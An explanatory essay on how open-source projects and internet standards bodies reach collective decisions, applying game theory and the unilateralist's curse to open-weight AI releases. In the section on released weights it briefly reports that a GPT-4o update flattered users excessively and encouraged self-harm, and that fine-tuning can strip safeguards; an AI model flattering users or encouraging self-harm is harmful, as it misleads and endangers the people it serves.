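# Open-source governance norms and collective decisions: from internet protocols to open AI models

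## How open projects decide, and what kinds of agreement they need

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Open standards are public technical rules, such as those for sending email, that anyone may build on. Volunteers, universities and companies have been making both for decades, usually without a common employer or a government in charge, so they had to work out their own ways of settling disagreements.

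AI developers have adopted part of this tradition. Some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often without the training data or code. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Making such models safe sometimes requires several developers to act alike, for example by reporting incidents in one format, adopting the same safeguard, or all holding back a dangerous model. These are different kinds of agreement, and the habits of open projects suit some much better than others.

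### The norms a newcomer meets

Open projects vary a lot, but most share a few norms. Anyone may take part. Discussion happens on public mailing lists and code-hosting sites, where people can look up years later who objected to what. Groups seek consensus instead of waiting for orders. In *Governing the Anti-commons*, the economist Timothy Simcoe (2013) quotes a typical definition of consensus, which the American National Standards Institute uses when it accredits standards bodies. It requires "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", and a process for trying to resolve objections. Internet engineers use a similar idea, rough consensus, which a group reaches when it has considered and answered every objection, even if some people still object.

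Engineers also put a lot of weight on running code, treating a working implementation as evidence that a proposed standard is sound. People gain authority by contributing, and someone who submits good changes for long enough may become a maintainer, who can accept or reject changes to the project. Anyone who dislikes where a project is going may fork it, which means copying it and developing the copy separately.

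*Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter in the free software handbook *Producing OSS*, criticizes "bland responses" that credit everything to meritocracy, cooperation and running code. According to the chapter, these norms all play a part, but they do little to explain day-to-day decisions and don't explain how a project gets through a conflict.

### Open to whom?

The word "open" covers at least three separate things: a process in which anyone may take part in the decision, a record that lets anyone see how the decision was made, and a product that anyone may use and change. A project often has one of these without the others, though people tend to assume that they come together.

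Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine owned by the company Elastic, had a standard open source licence until February 2021, so the product was fully open. But Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, found that Elastic's own staff wrote 96% of the lines added in the year before that date. Only three outsiders made ten or more commits (recorded changes), and together they added less than 1% of the new lines. Many accredited standards bodies show the reverse pattern. They let any interested party participate but, as Simcoe notes, historically funded themselves by selling copies of the finished standard.

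Open AI models mostly resemble Elasticsearch. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and reviewed earlier research. Most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration until the weights are public. Exceptions include the BigScience Workshop, which brought in more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries to build the BLOOM model, and Marin, a newer project that exposes its whole research process from the first day. But outsiders usually arrive after the release, so they have no say in whether to release at all, which is often the most important decision for safety.

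### Who holds the power

Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. In a standards body, a working group's chair steers the discussion and judges when it is over. Funders decide which of these people can afford to take part. Many larger projects also have a foundation, a non-profit that holds the project's assets and maintains its rules so that no single company controls the project.

The difference a foundation makes is easiest to see in a project that lacked one, such as Redis, a database owned by a company of the same name. In the year to March 2024, twelve regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of all commits, against 28% from six regular contributors on its own staff. The company moved Redis to a more restrictive licence on 20 March 2024 on its own decision, although a simple reading of "authority earned by contribution" would have given the outsiders a large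 say. Foster points out that a company can do this only when it controls a project's governance and, in some cases, has had contributors sign over their copyright. Over the next six months, no outsider made five or more commits to Redis. Many of the outside contributors had gone to Valkey, a fork that started eight days after the licence change under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many such projects. Of the 29 regular contributors to Valkey in its first half-year, 18 had worked on Redis before.

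Money also shapes standards bodies, though less visibly. An old study that Simcoe cites matched product catalogues to meeting rosters for an early Ethernet standard and found that only 71 of the 245 firms that implemented it had sent anyone to the technical committee. The committee was open to everybody, but small firms with no one to send had little say. Keeping up a presence is expensive. Hewlett Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003, and IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards work in 2005.

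### Exit, voice and the fork

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gave the standard vocabulary for how people respond when they are unhappy with a firm or an organisation. They can leave (exit) or complain to whoever is in charge (voice). People who feel loyal to an organisation will put up with more and argue for longer before leaving. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) distinguishes affective voice, which tries to persuade or mobilise people, such as an angry thread, from effective voice, which has a binding result under known rules, such as a vote. They argue that online communities provide plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice.

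Open-source licences let developers fork a project, leaving with a full copy of it, which *Open source communities and forks* (2021) calls a new form of exit. The main effect of forking may come from the threat alone. *Producing OSS* compares a project leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the entire territory at any moment and move to the copy. Such a ruler would have to govern with care, which is how the handbook explains why even projects with a so-called dictator behave like democracies on the big questions. Actual forks are rare because they usually hurt everyone, so the leader compromises to avoid one.

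That argument is good, but it works better in some projects than in others. When HashiCorp put its infrastructure tool Terraform under a restrictive licence in August 2023, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking it to reconsider. It didn't, and after 15 days the objectors launched a fork named OpenTofu. Copying the code took no effort, but maintaining it was harder because, as Foster found, nobody on the new project had ever contributed to Terraform. In the first year, 31 regular contributors did the work, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines. A fork also doesn't automatically spread power. Amazon owned its fork of Elasticsearch for more than three years before moving it to a foundation.

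Standards are harder to fork than code, because two rival versions of an email format are less useful than one. *Governance without rules* concludes that if people cannot take a standard to another forum, the existing forum needs rules that protect them, and that such rules make it slow.

All of this concerns disagreements about what to build. If half the developers want one design and half want another, a fork gives each side its own version, and the world is probably no worse off. But when developers agree to hold something back, any one of them can undo the agreement by releasing it.

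### Three games

A simple game makes the difference precise. Two AI developers, A and B, each choose without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. An agreement holds without enforcement if neither developer could do better by breaking it alone.

| Game | The joint option | Both choose it | Only A chooses it | Neither chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
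| Coordination | Use format X instead of format Y | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |
| Assurance | Adopt a safeguard | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| Social dilemma | Withhold a model | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |

In a coordination game, everyone gains by making the same choice, so nobody has to enforce an agreement. Once A and B have settled on format X, if either switches to Y alone, that party's payoff drops from 3 to 0. Each needs to know what the other will do, and a public document is enough for that.

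In real format disputes, each side usually wants its own format to win. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model such disputes as a war of attrition, in which the proposal whose backers hold out longest wins. The delay is useful up to a point, since people with a better proposal will wait longer for it. But picking at random immediately can be better than waiting, and letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock can be better than either, even if the outsider knows nothing about the quality of the proposals.

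In an assurance game, each party will take a burdensome joint step only if confident that the others will too. Here the safeguard is worth 4 to each developer if both adopt it. A lone adopter gets 1, because it bears the burden while the other carries on as before, and a developer that skips the safeguard gets 3 whatever the other does. There are two stable outcomes, both adopting and both skipping, and the second is worse for both developers. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other to adopt. If developer A thinks B will adopt with probability *q*, adopting is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A on average, which is more than 3 only when *q* is above two thirds.

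Larger groups make this harder. Suppose the safeguard pays off only if ten other developers all adopt it, and each is 95% likely to, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That is less than two thirds, so a cautious developer skips the safeguard even though each partner is almost certainly reliable. Public records and running code can help a good deal, because they let A check that the others have adopted it.

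In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all hold back, but each gains by not holding back. Suppose A and B each decide whether to release a model. If B withholds, A gets 3 by withholding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by withholding and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Promises and perfect transparency don't change this, because even if A is certain that B will withhold, A still gets more by releasing.

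Changing the payoffs does change the outcome. A penalty of more than one point for release makes withholding the better choice in every case. Repetition can also work if the two developers face the same choice repeatedly and each threatens to release forever after if the other does so once. Withholding is then stable as long as each values the next round at least half as much as the present one, which is not a demanding condition for ordinary commercial rivals. Repetition helps little if one particular release would do the serious damage, since there may be no later round in which to punish it.

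*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies safety problems in the same way: standard-setting is a coordination problem, adoption of safe practices is an assurance problem (also called the stag hunt), and capability races are a social dilemma (the prisoner's dilemma). This classification is plausible, but it need not always hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, and finds four different strategic "worlds" depending on how much each state fears a catastrophe compared with losing to its rival. In one of them, both states find it rational to pause without a treaty. Similarly, a developer in the table will hold back without any threat of a penalty if it believes that releasing would do it more than one point of harm. Much of any argument over joint restraint is therefore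 about which game the developers are in.

### Why standards bodies are good at including people and bad at punishing them

Simcoe's chapter helps explain why open institutions handle these games so unevenly. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how people manage a shared irrigation system or fishery by themselves. A shared fishery is at risk of overuse because each fisher keeps the full profit from an extra catch but bears only a fraction of the damage to the stock. Ostrom found that many communities avoid this without government control or private ownership, and she drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted.

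A technical standard has the opposite problem, over-exclusion, also known as the anti-commons. Each new user makes a standard more valuable to the others, who gain another device to connect to, rather than wearing it out. But if many firms hold patents on parts of it and each sets the fee that suits it best, regardless of the effect on the others, the total price drives users away and everyone loses, including the patent holders. Simcoe argues that because the two problems mirror each other, Ostrom's principles apply to standards with some changes.

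Four of the eight principles concern organisation, and they transfer easily. Rules should fit local conditions, the people affected by the rules should help change them, outside authorities should let the group govern itself, and small groups should nest inside larger ones, as working groups do inside a standards body. The other four concern enforcement: clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small and grow, and cheap ways of resolving conflicts. Standards bodies do fairly well on some of these. For example, engineers bring their products to "plug fests" to see whether they work together, and a vendor whose product fails has a strong incentive to fix it.

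Standards bodies have the most trouble with penalties. In a fishery, the natural punishment is to exclude the offender, which also relieves pressure on the fish. Excluding someone from a shared standard shrinks the network and hurts the people doing the punishing. Standards bodies can withhold a logo, expel a member or withdraw a standard, but Simcoe had trouble finding examples of the gradual escalation that Ostrom saw. Boundaries are also a problem, because many bodies ask patent holders only to promise "reasonable" licence terms without defining the term. Patents declared to such bodies were five to seven times more likely to end up in court than comparable patents.

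None of this matters much for coordination games, because the members want to comply anyway. A dangerous model release looks more like over-fishing, because the releaser gets the benefit and other people bear much of the harm. The remedy for that kind of problem is to deny some people access, which standards bodies were never built to do. Open source licences go further by giving up in advance the right to exclude anyone.

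### Released weights stay released

Open-weight models differ from open source AI, although companies often use the terms interchangeably. According to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the main definition of open source, open weights typically come without the training code, the training data or a full account of that data. Someone who downloads the weights can run and adjust the model, but can't reproduce it or trace where a fault came from. People disagree about how much more a developer must share for a model to count as open source AI. For misuse, though, the weights matter most. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that access to the weights allows people to repurpose a model, whatever the licence forbids.

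Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have removed its own copy and published a better one, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

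Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are separate programs, and anyone running the model can switch them off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training on a modest set of examples (fine-tuning) can do it, sometimes by accident. The developer has no central service through which to notice misuse or block an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that managing the misuse of open-weight models is a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released.

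Ordinary software can't be recalled either, but most of its users want security fixes. When a program has a security hole, the people running it are the likely victims. Someone using a model to do harm doesn't want to install a safer one. The permanence also has benefits. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the frontier, and that research does not depend on DeepSeek's continued goodwill.

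However, the many developers do not all judge risk the same way. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows when any one member of a group can act for all of them. Harmful actions can result even when every agent wants only the common good and acts only if the action seems to do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, and each agent's estimate equals that value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, most agents will see that, but the agent with the most optimistic estimate may not, and can act without the others' agreement.

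If each of *N* agents has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 20 developers could each release a certain harmful model, and each independently has a 5% chance of judging the release worthwhile. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%, even though each developer judges correctly 95% of the time. The chance of a release would be 23% with five developers and 92% with 50.

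The chance that at least one of the 20 developers wrongly releases a model depends heavily on the assumption that their errors are independent. Developers read the same papers, run similar tests and hire from the same places, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If the 20 fell into five groups whose members always judged alike, there would in effect be only five decisions, and the chance would drop to 23%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5%. Talking to one another also makes their judgements more alike. But shared judgement protects only when it is sound, and in the one case in 20 where it isn't, all of them would be ready to release. Differences in caution do not lower the chance. If errors are independent and the average developer has a 5% chance of error, a mix of careful and careless developers gives a figure of 64% or higher.

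The model does not include commercial motives. A developer that stands to profit from a release has a reason to go ahead even without misjudging the risk, which is the social dilemma again. Honest error and the social dilemma probably occur together in practice, but they need different solutions. Better information helps developers who are honestly mistaken, but not those who know the risk and prefer the payoff of 4.

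Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways of avoiding the unilateralist's curse. The agents can pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can demand a wider margin of safety, because if everyone else is holding back, one's own estimate is probably too high. In the paper's worked example with four agents, each should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the error. The agents can also go on disagreeing but leave the decision to a vote, an institution or even an arbitrary member of the group. The paper considers letting the tallest member decide, and this works surprisingly well. It also describes a real case from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following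 February produced guidelines.

The usual objection is that much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people already face many pressures to conform, and that a general rule of conformity would hold back new ideas even more. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) draws what seems a fair distinction. A researcher with a promising but doubtful drug should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. The curse matters for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which have no such later stage. Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories. An open-weight release fits the description well, because there is no later stage at which to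 withdraw it.

By the same arithmetic, good proposals fail too often if any one member can block them. Suppose 20 people in a standards group each have a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a useful safeguard, and the group requires unanimity. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 64%. Rough consensus handles this fairly well, because the group can hear the objection, answer it and go ahead. But the group can't overrule a lone developer who wants to release a model, because the developer doesn't need its agreement to upload a file.

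## The Request for Comments series and rough consensus

Rough consensus comes from the engineers who built the internet. For their first two decades they had little need to define it, because there were few of them and the US government paid for much of the work. From the start, they routinely circulated ideas before anyone was sure of them. Most of the formal rules came later, after a 1992 dispute in which the engineers opposed their own leaders.

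### Notes that nobody had to finish

In early 1969 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, was preparing to connect computers at four universities and research institutes in a network, the ARPANET. The computers were of different makes and needed software to exchange data. Much of the job of writing it fell to graduate students, who had no authority over one another. That April one of them, Steve Crocker of the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote up their discussions so far as Request for Comments 1, or RFC 1. He warned readers that "very little of what is here is firm".

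RFC 3, which Crocker wrote the same month, set very few rules for later notes. A note could be a single sentence, a question with no attempted answer, or a proposal with no background. Crocker wanted notes to be "timely rather than polished" because people tend to treat anything in writing as authoritative and hesitate to publish unfinished work. He hoped the notes would make it easier to publish such work and to exchange tentative ideas.

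These loose rules made it easier to agree. An engineer who publishes a half-formed idea can drop it without much embarrassment when someone points out a flaw, whereas a company that has worked for two years on a finished proposal will defend it. Early publication also lets readers catch mistakes before anyone has built equipment around them. Each note had a number and a fixed text, so two people in different cities could be sure they were building the same thing, which is most of what the parties in a coordination game need.

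The notes were also free to read. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Dave Crocker (2026) recalls that early internet engineers kept meeting strangers abroad who had read the RFCs, as he did in 1997 at the northern end of Borneo. Crocker, who is Steve's brother and worked on internet standards for decades, thinks the internet's designs got far more outside review than their main rival did because the documents were free.

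### The official alternative

That rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that most governments and computer companies expected to win. In *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), the historian Andrew Russell traces the split to a failed attempt at international agreement. From 1972, an informal group of American, British and French researchers worked on a common design for packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks and sends each one separately. They wanted a network with no fixed connection between sender and receiver. Telephone companies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitated a phone call.

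The researchers agreed on a protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the international telephone standards committee, which rejected it as risky and untested. After this attempt at broad international consensus failed, the researchers' chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and went to work with Bob Kahn at ARPA. He and Kahn developed TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, within a small community of ARPA contractors that, as Russell puts it, they could control.

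Many of those who stayed turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which started the OSI committee in 1977. Its first full meeting, in 1978, drew delegates from ten countries, and almost everyone had a product or a pet project to protect. Every standard had to pass through four draft stages. When the computer engineers and the telephone engineers couldn't agree on connections, they put both designs into the standard, which made it bigger and harder to build. Even the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply" set off complaints.

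OSI still had official support. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department told government agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers starting in August 1990. But working products were slow to arrive. In 1989 the OSI supporter Brian Carpenter received a standing ovation for a talk entitled "Is OSI Too Late?"

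### The revolt of 1992

By the early 1990s, engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. Its addresses were 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, and the network was growing fast. Two bodies were mainly responsible for internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone could join, did the technical work in its working groups. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small group of respected veterans, had the final say on what became a standard.

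The IAB met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992 and favoured building the next version of the Internet Protocol on CLNP, an OSI protocol with longer addresses. Exactly what it decided is still disputed. Dave Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, calls the decision a premature selection that cut off a community evaluation already under way. Tony Li, another engineer, answered in the same discussion that the board had only said CLNP was in the lead. Crocker replied that, if so, the whole community had misheard and the board must have misrepresented itself in its own minutes.

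Objections came quickly. In *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, a message sent to the main mailing lists on 2 July, Craig Partridge (1992) argued that if the internet shared a protocol with OSI, every future change would also need approval from ISO, which did not test designs before standardising them. If the internet community went ahead with its own version anyway, manufacturers would have to support two. He also argued that although CLNP solved the address shortage, it lacked multicasting (sending one stream to many receivers at once), which already worked on the internet. He reckoned CLNP was about five years behind on that point. He asked the board at least to develop one other approach in parallel, since a recent change in how networks allocated addresses had allowed more time.

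The IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 13 to 17 July. Its *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1992) record 687 attendees, a new high and 28% more than at the previous meeting. At least four proposals for the next protocol were under discussion. Under one, IP Address Encapsulation, computers would keep their old addresses inside longer ones, and the first stage would need no new software on users' machines. Its presenters reported that they had added it to a widely used version of Unix in under a week, with about 400 lines of new code. They also listed "no issues of protocol ownership" among its advantages over the CLNP plan.

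Dave Clark, who had chaired the IAB from 1981 to 1989, spoke at that meeting. Most of the surviving slides concern video, telephone companies and security, but the talk is famous for a short creed, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) quotes in full. It begins "We reject: kings, presidents and voting" and says the engineers believe instead in "rough consensus and running code".

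The IAB dropped its choice, and over the following months a working group under Steve Crocker rewrote the rules. The new rules gave the power to approve standards to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members run the IETF's technical areas. The community also began to choose the members of both bodies through a nominating committee, with voting members drawn by lot from volunteers. According to Dave Crocker, only personal respect for the IAB's members saved it from being disbanded.

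Russell reads the episode as prejudice, with engineers shouting down anything from OSI and sacking their leaders for heresy. Crocker says that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning on its merits, and that people were angry because the board had pre-empted them. Crocker was not a neutral witness, since he sat on the IESG and was one of the two people presenting IP Address Encapsulation that week. But his version has support from the other camp. Carpenter (2013), who had earlier asked whether OSI was too late, says in *OSI* that the CLNP proposal stayed in the technical evaluation until May 1994. He also confirms that control over future changes mattered a great deal to some people, though it was never a formal condition. It seems that engineers objected to being overruled, and that many would also have fought hard against sharing control with ISO, whoever had proposed it.

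### Did openness beat OSI?

Internet engineers have often told this story as a victory of openness over bureaucracy. Russell argues instead that OSI's commitment to openness was its fatal flaw. ISO's rules let any interested party take part, including companies that gained from delay. One American delegate said that IBM's representatives played the quarrelling delegations "like a violin". Crocker, however, remembers OSI as tightly closed.

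Part of the disagreement is over what "open" means. OSI's process was fairly open, at least to companies and national bodies that could afford to send people. Its records and finished standards were much less open, since equipment makers had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. The internet, by contrast, started with free documents and a small circle of participants. Crocker dates completely open participation to about 1987, four years after ARPA had moved its whole network to TCP/IP, so open participation can't explain the internet's early lead.

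Government money explains much of the spread of TCP/IP. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, notably the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. Then, on 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old ARPANET protocol, and any contractor that wanted to stay connected had to switch. Crocker objects that central funding did not mean central decisions, and that daily work still depended on persuading a lot of independent people. That is probably true of the design work, but ARPA imposed the switch and set its date on its own authority.

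Yet the same government also backed OSI with a purchasing mandate, and OSI still failed. The difference seems to be that the money spent on TCP/IP bought software that other people could use for free. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a computing manager saw TCP/IP as free and only needing to be loaded, and OSI as more complete and elaborate but expensive. Subsidy and free implementations are therefore not really competing explanations, because the subsidy paid for the implementations.

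Timing also helped TCP/IP. The internet's managers kept commercial traffic off the government-funded backbone until the early 1990s, so for most of the 1980s OSI was the obvious plan for a business that wanted to link different makes of computer. If OSI products had been ready and cheap in 1985, they might well have won. By the time businesses could use the internet freely, TCP/IP had been in use for years, and each network that joined the internet made TCP/IP more attractive to others.

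Crocker also credits the decision rule. He says OSI required unanimity and so ended up with the union of everyone's wish lists, while the internet engineers could proceed over a minority's objections and ended up with the intersection. His account fits the double design for connections but slightly oversimplifies the rules. Farrell and Simcoe note that ISO's later procedures let two thirds of the participating members approve a draft, provided they had tried to resolve the negative votes.

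The contest between the internet protocols and OSI is a single case, so nobody can properly separate the causes of its outcome. The case is strongest for free documents and working code, though public money paid for much of the code. It is weaker for open participation, because OSI also had a version of that and was hurt by it.

### How a chair judges consensus

A proposal now begins as an Internet Draft, which anyone may submit and which expires after six months unless revised. A working group discusses the draft, mostly by email. When the chair thinks the group has reached rough consensus, the group holds a last call for comments and sends the draft to the IESG. The IESG asks the whole IETF for comments before it approves publication as an RFC.

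For years the rules were vague about how the chair should judge rough consensus. A 1994 version referred to the "dominant view" of the group, and a 1998 version added that 51% was not enough and that 99% was better than rough. In RFC 7282, the 2014 document that quotes Clark's creed, Pete Resnick rejected judging consensus by how many people agree. The IETF published it as a statement of principles, so it isn't binding, but it is the fullest account of what rough consensus means.

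According to Resnick, a chair should look for unanswered objections instead of counting supporters. Asking whether anyone can't live with choice A brings out the serious problems, whereas asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?" invites people to list their preferences. The group then has to address each objection by understanding it, weighing it and giving a reason for its decision, but it doesn't have to change the design to accommodate it. If an objector is still unhappy after that, the consensus is rough.

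Some apparent agreements don't count as rough consensus. If a minority gives up from exhaustion, its objection is still unresolved. If two people agree to drop valid complaints about each other's proposals, the group is left with two unsolved problems.

The IETF has participants but no members, so it can't hold a proper vote. At meetings, the chair sometimes asks people to hum for one option and then for the other. This gives a rough idea of the room's preference without producing a number that people could mistake for a result. Humming is properly used at the start of a discussion. If one option gets a much stronger hum, the chair can ask its opponents to explain what is wrong with it. When the room divides evenly, some groups have tossed a coin to decide which option to discuss first, but they still reject that option if it has a fatal flaw.

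In one of Resnick's examples, a working group of more than 100 active people likes a new protocol, but five of them object that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down when traffic builds up. Nobody answers the objection. The chair issues a last call, and 100 people write in to say the document is ready. The chair still cannot find rough consensus, however large the majority, because nobody has dealt with the objection.

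Suppose the chair sends the question back, and an engineer posts measurements showing that the protocol sends too little traffic to cause congestion. The group discusses the figures, and the five still object. The chair now has to judge whether the group understood the complaint, whether it considered what would happen if it changed nothing, and whether the protocol still meets the technical requirements. If so, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the split is still 100 to five, because the group has now addressed the objection. A careful chair would also state the objection and the group's answer, and ask whether anyone had a different objection.

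Resnick also imagines six experts working on a protocol, one of whom wants to replace a well-tested algorithm with a more elegant one. The other five reply that the old one works well enough and carries less risk. The sixth expert then recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company and some of them from sales, to write in support of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets none, so the five can prevail over the 100. But if one of the recruits had pointed out a real defect in the old algorithm, the five would have had to answer it.

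This protects a minority with a good argument and makes packing a meeting pointless. It also gives a lot of power to the chair, who decides what counts as an answer to an objection. That decision is easier when people disagree about whether a protocol will congest a network than when they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement will settle. Crocker, who admires Resnick's account, said in 2026 that it seems to describe the IETF much less well than it used to.

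The main check on a chair is an appeal. RFC 2026, which Scott Bradner edited in 1996, sets out the process. Someone who believes that a working group ignored their views, or made a technical choice that seriously endangers the quality of the result, first raises the matter with the chair. They can then appeal to the area director responsible for the group, the full IESG and finally the IAB. Appellants must describe the facts in detail and start the appeal within two months of the decision becoming public. The IAB can annul a decision and send it back, but it can't approve a standard in the IESG's place, so the settlement of 1992 still holds. The trustees of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair.

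People who appeal therefore argue their case to members of their own community, at least some of whom may already have approved the document. Objectors to a current encryption standard are appealing a declaration of consensus in this way.

### Suits and beards

The internet's commercial success raised the share of IETF participants who came from private companies, from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. The IETF also became slower at setting standards. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), a manuscript that became an *American Economic Review* article in 2012, examines whether the two changes were connected. Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that working groups received from 1993 to 2003. The main analysis covers 2,601 of them, all revised at least once. Proposals that became standards took 774 days on average.

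For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net. Comparing this share with delay would prove little on its own, since commercial groups might have harder problems or slower chairs. But the IETF also publishes RFCs that are not standards, such as experiments, background information and ideas too controversial to endorse. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group. A slow chair delays both kinds of RFC, but companies have little reason to fight over the non-standards because only standards create commercial winners and losers.

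Simcoe therefore used the nonstandards as a control. The gap in delay between standards and nonstandards grew by 7.8 days for each extra percentage point of private-sector participation. That participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies that the gap widened by about 234 days (30 × 7.8), or nearly eight months.

The 234 days are the growth in the gap between standards and nonstandards, and slower standards account for only part of it. In the same calculation, nonstandards got 3.3 days faster with each point, so standards slowed by about 4.5 days a point, or 135 days in all. Simcoe assumes that standards would have sped up too if nobody had been fighting over them, which is reasonable but untested here. In other versions of the analysis, the estimated effect ranges from 4.2 to 12.3 days a point. The estimate could also be biased if authors moved their most contested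 drafts off the standards track, as some did. One draft intended as a standard went through 48 revisions before the IETF published it as an informational document. When Simcoe tried to correct for this, the estimated effect got larger.

Drafts with academic or non-profit authors showed a further gap of about five months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, since a large company can give way in one working group and get something back in another. The conflict was also worst in applications, where new products were appearing, and weaker in the older, more settled parts of the network. These findings don't show that the delay was bad on balance, because a slower standard may be a better one. Companies have also continued to participate. Weyrauch and Winzen found in *Internet fragmentation, political structuring, and organizational concentration in transnational engineering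 networks* that by 2018 six companies supplied over 40% of RFC authors.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

The war-of-attrition model of Farrell and Simcoe shows how a fair process can produce such delays. Two companies each propose a standard. Each knows the quality of its own proposal, *q*, but not the other's. There is no room for compromise or payment, so both wait until one concedes. The winner then receives *W* times the quality of the chosen proposal and the loser receives *L* times that quality, where *W* is larger than *L*. Everyone is better off with a good standard, but each would rather it were their own. The model measures this vested interest as

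*v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*

so *v* is 1 if winning is worth twice as much as losing, and 2 if it is worth three times as much.

A company with a weak proposal concedes early, because it would gain more from its rival's probably better one. A company with a strong proposal has more to win and holds out longer. The better proposal therefore always wins, and the price is the wait. If the weaker proposal has quality *q*, the share of the standard's value left when its sponsor concedes is

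[*K*(*q*) / *μ*]^*v*

Here *μ* is the average quality of all possible proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals of quality *q* or better. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to (1 − *q*²)^*v*. When *v* is 1, a contest wastes 25% of the value if the weaker proposal has quality 0.5, and 64% if it has quality 0.8. The waste is greatest when both proposals are good, because neither side will give way and it hardly matters which one wins.

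Now add a neutral participant who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal, but can end the contest at any time by tossing a coin. The best moment comes when the weak proposals would already have dropped out and more waiting would cost more than it revealed. With quality spread evenly, that is when every proposal below 1/(1 + 2*v*) would have conceded, or one third if *v* is 1. Companies with weaker proposals still concede on their own, and the rest wait for the coin. The formulas give these average results, on a scale where choosing the better proposal immediately would be worth 0.67:

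| Vested interest | Toss a coin at once | Wait until one side concedes | Neutral tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| *v* = 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The tie-breaker does best in both rows, and waiting beats an immediate toss only in the first. Companies would still disagree about when to toss the coin because, as Farrell and Simcoe point out, those with better proposals want the contest to run longer first. Companies can also shorten the delay by promising to license their patents cheaply, which lowers the stakes, *v*. As *v* approaches zero, so does the delay.

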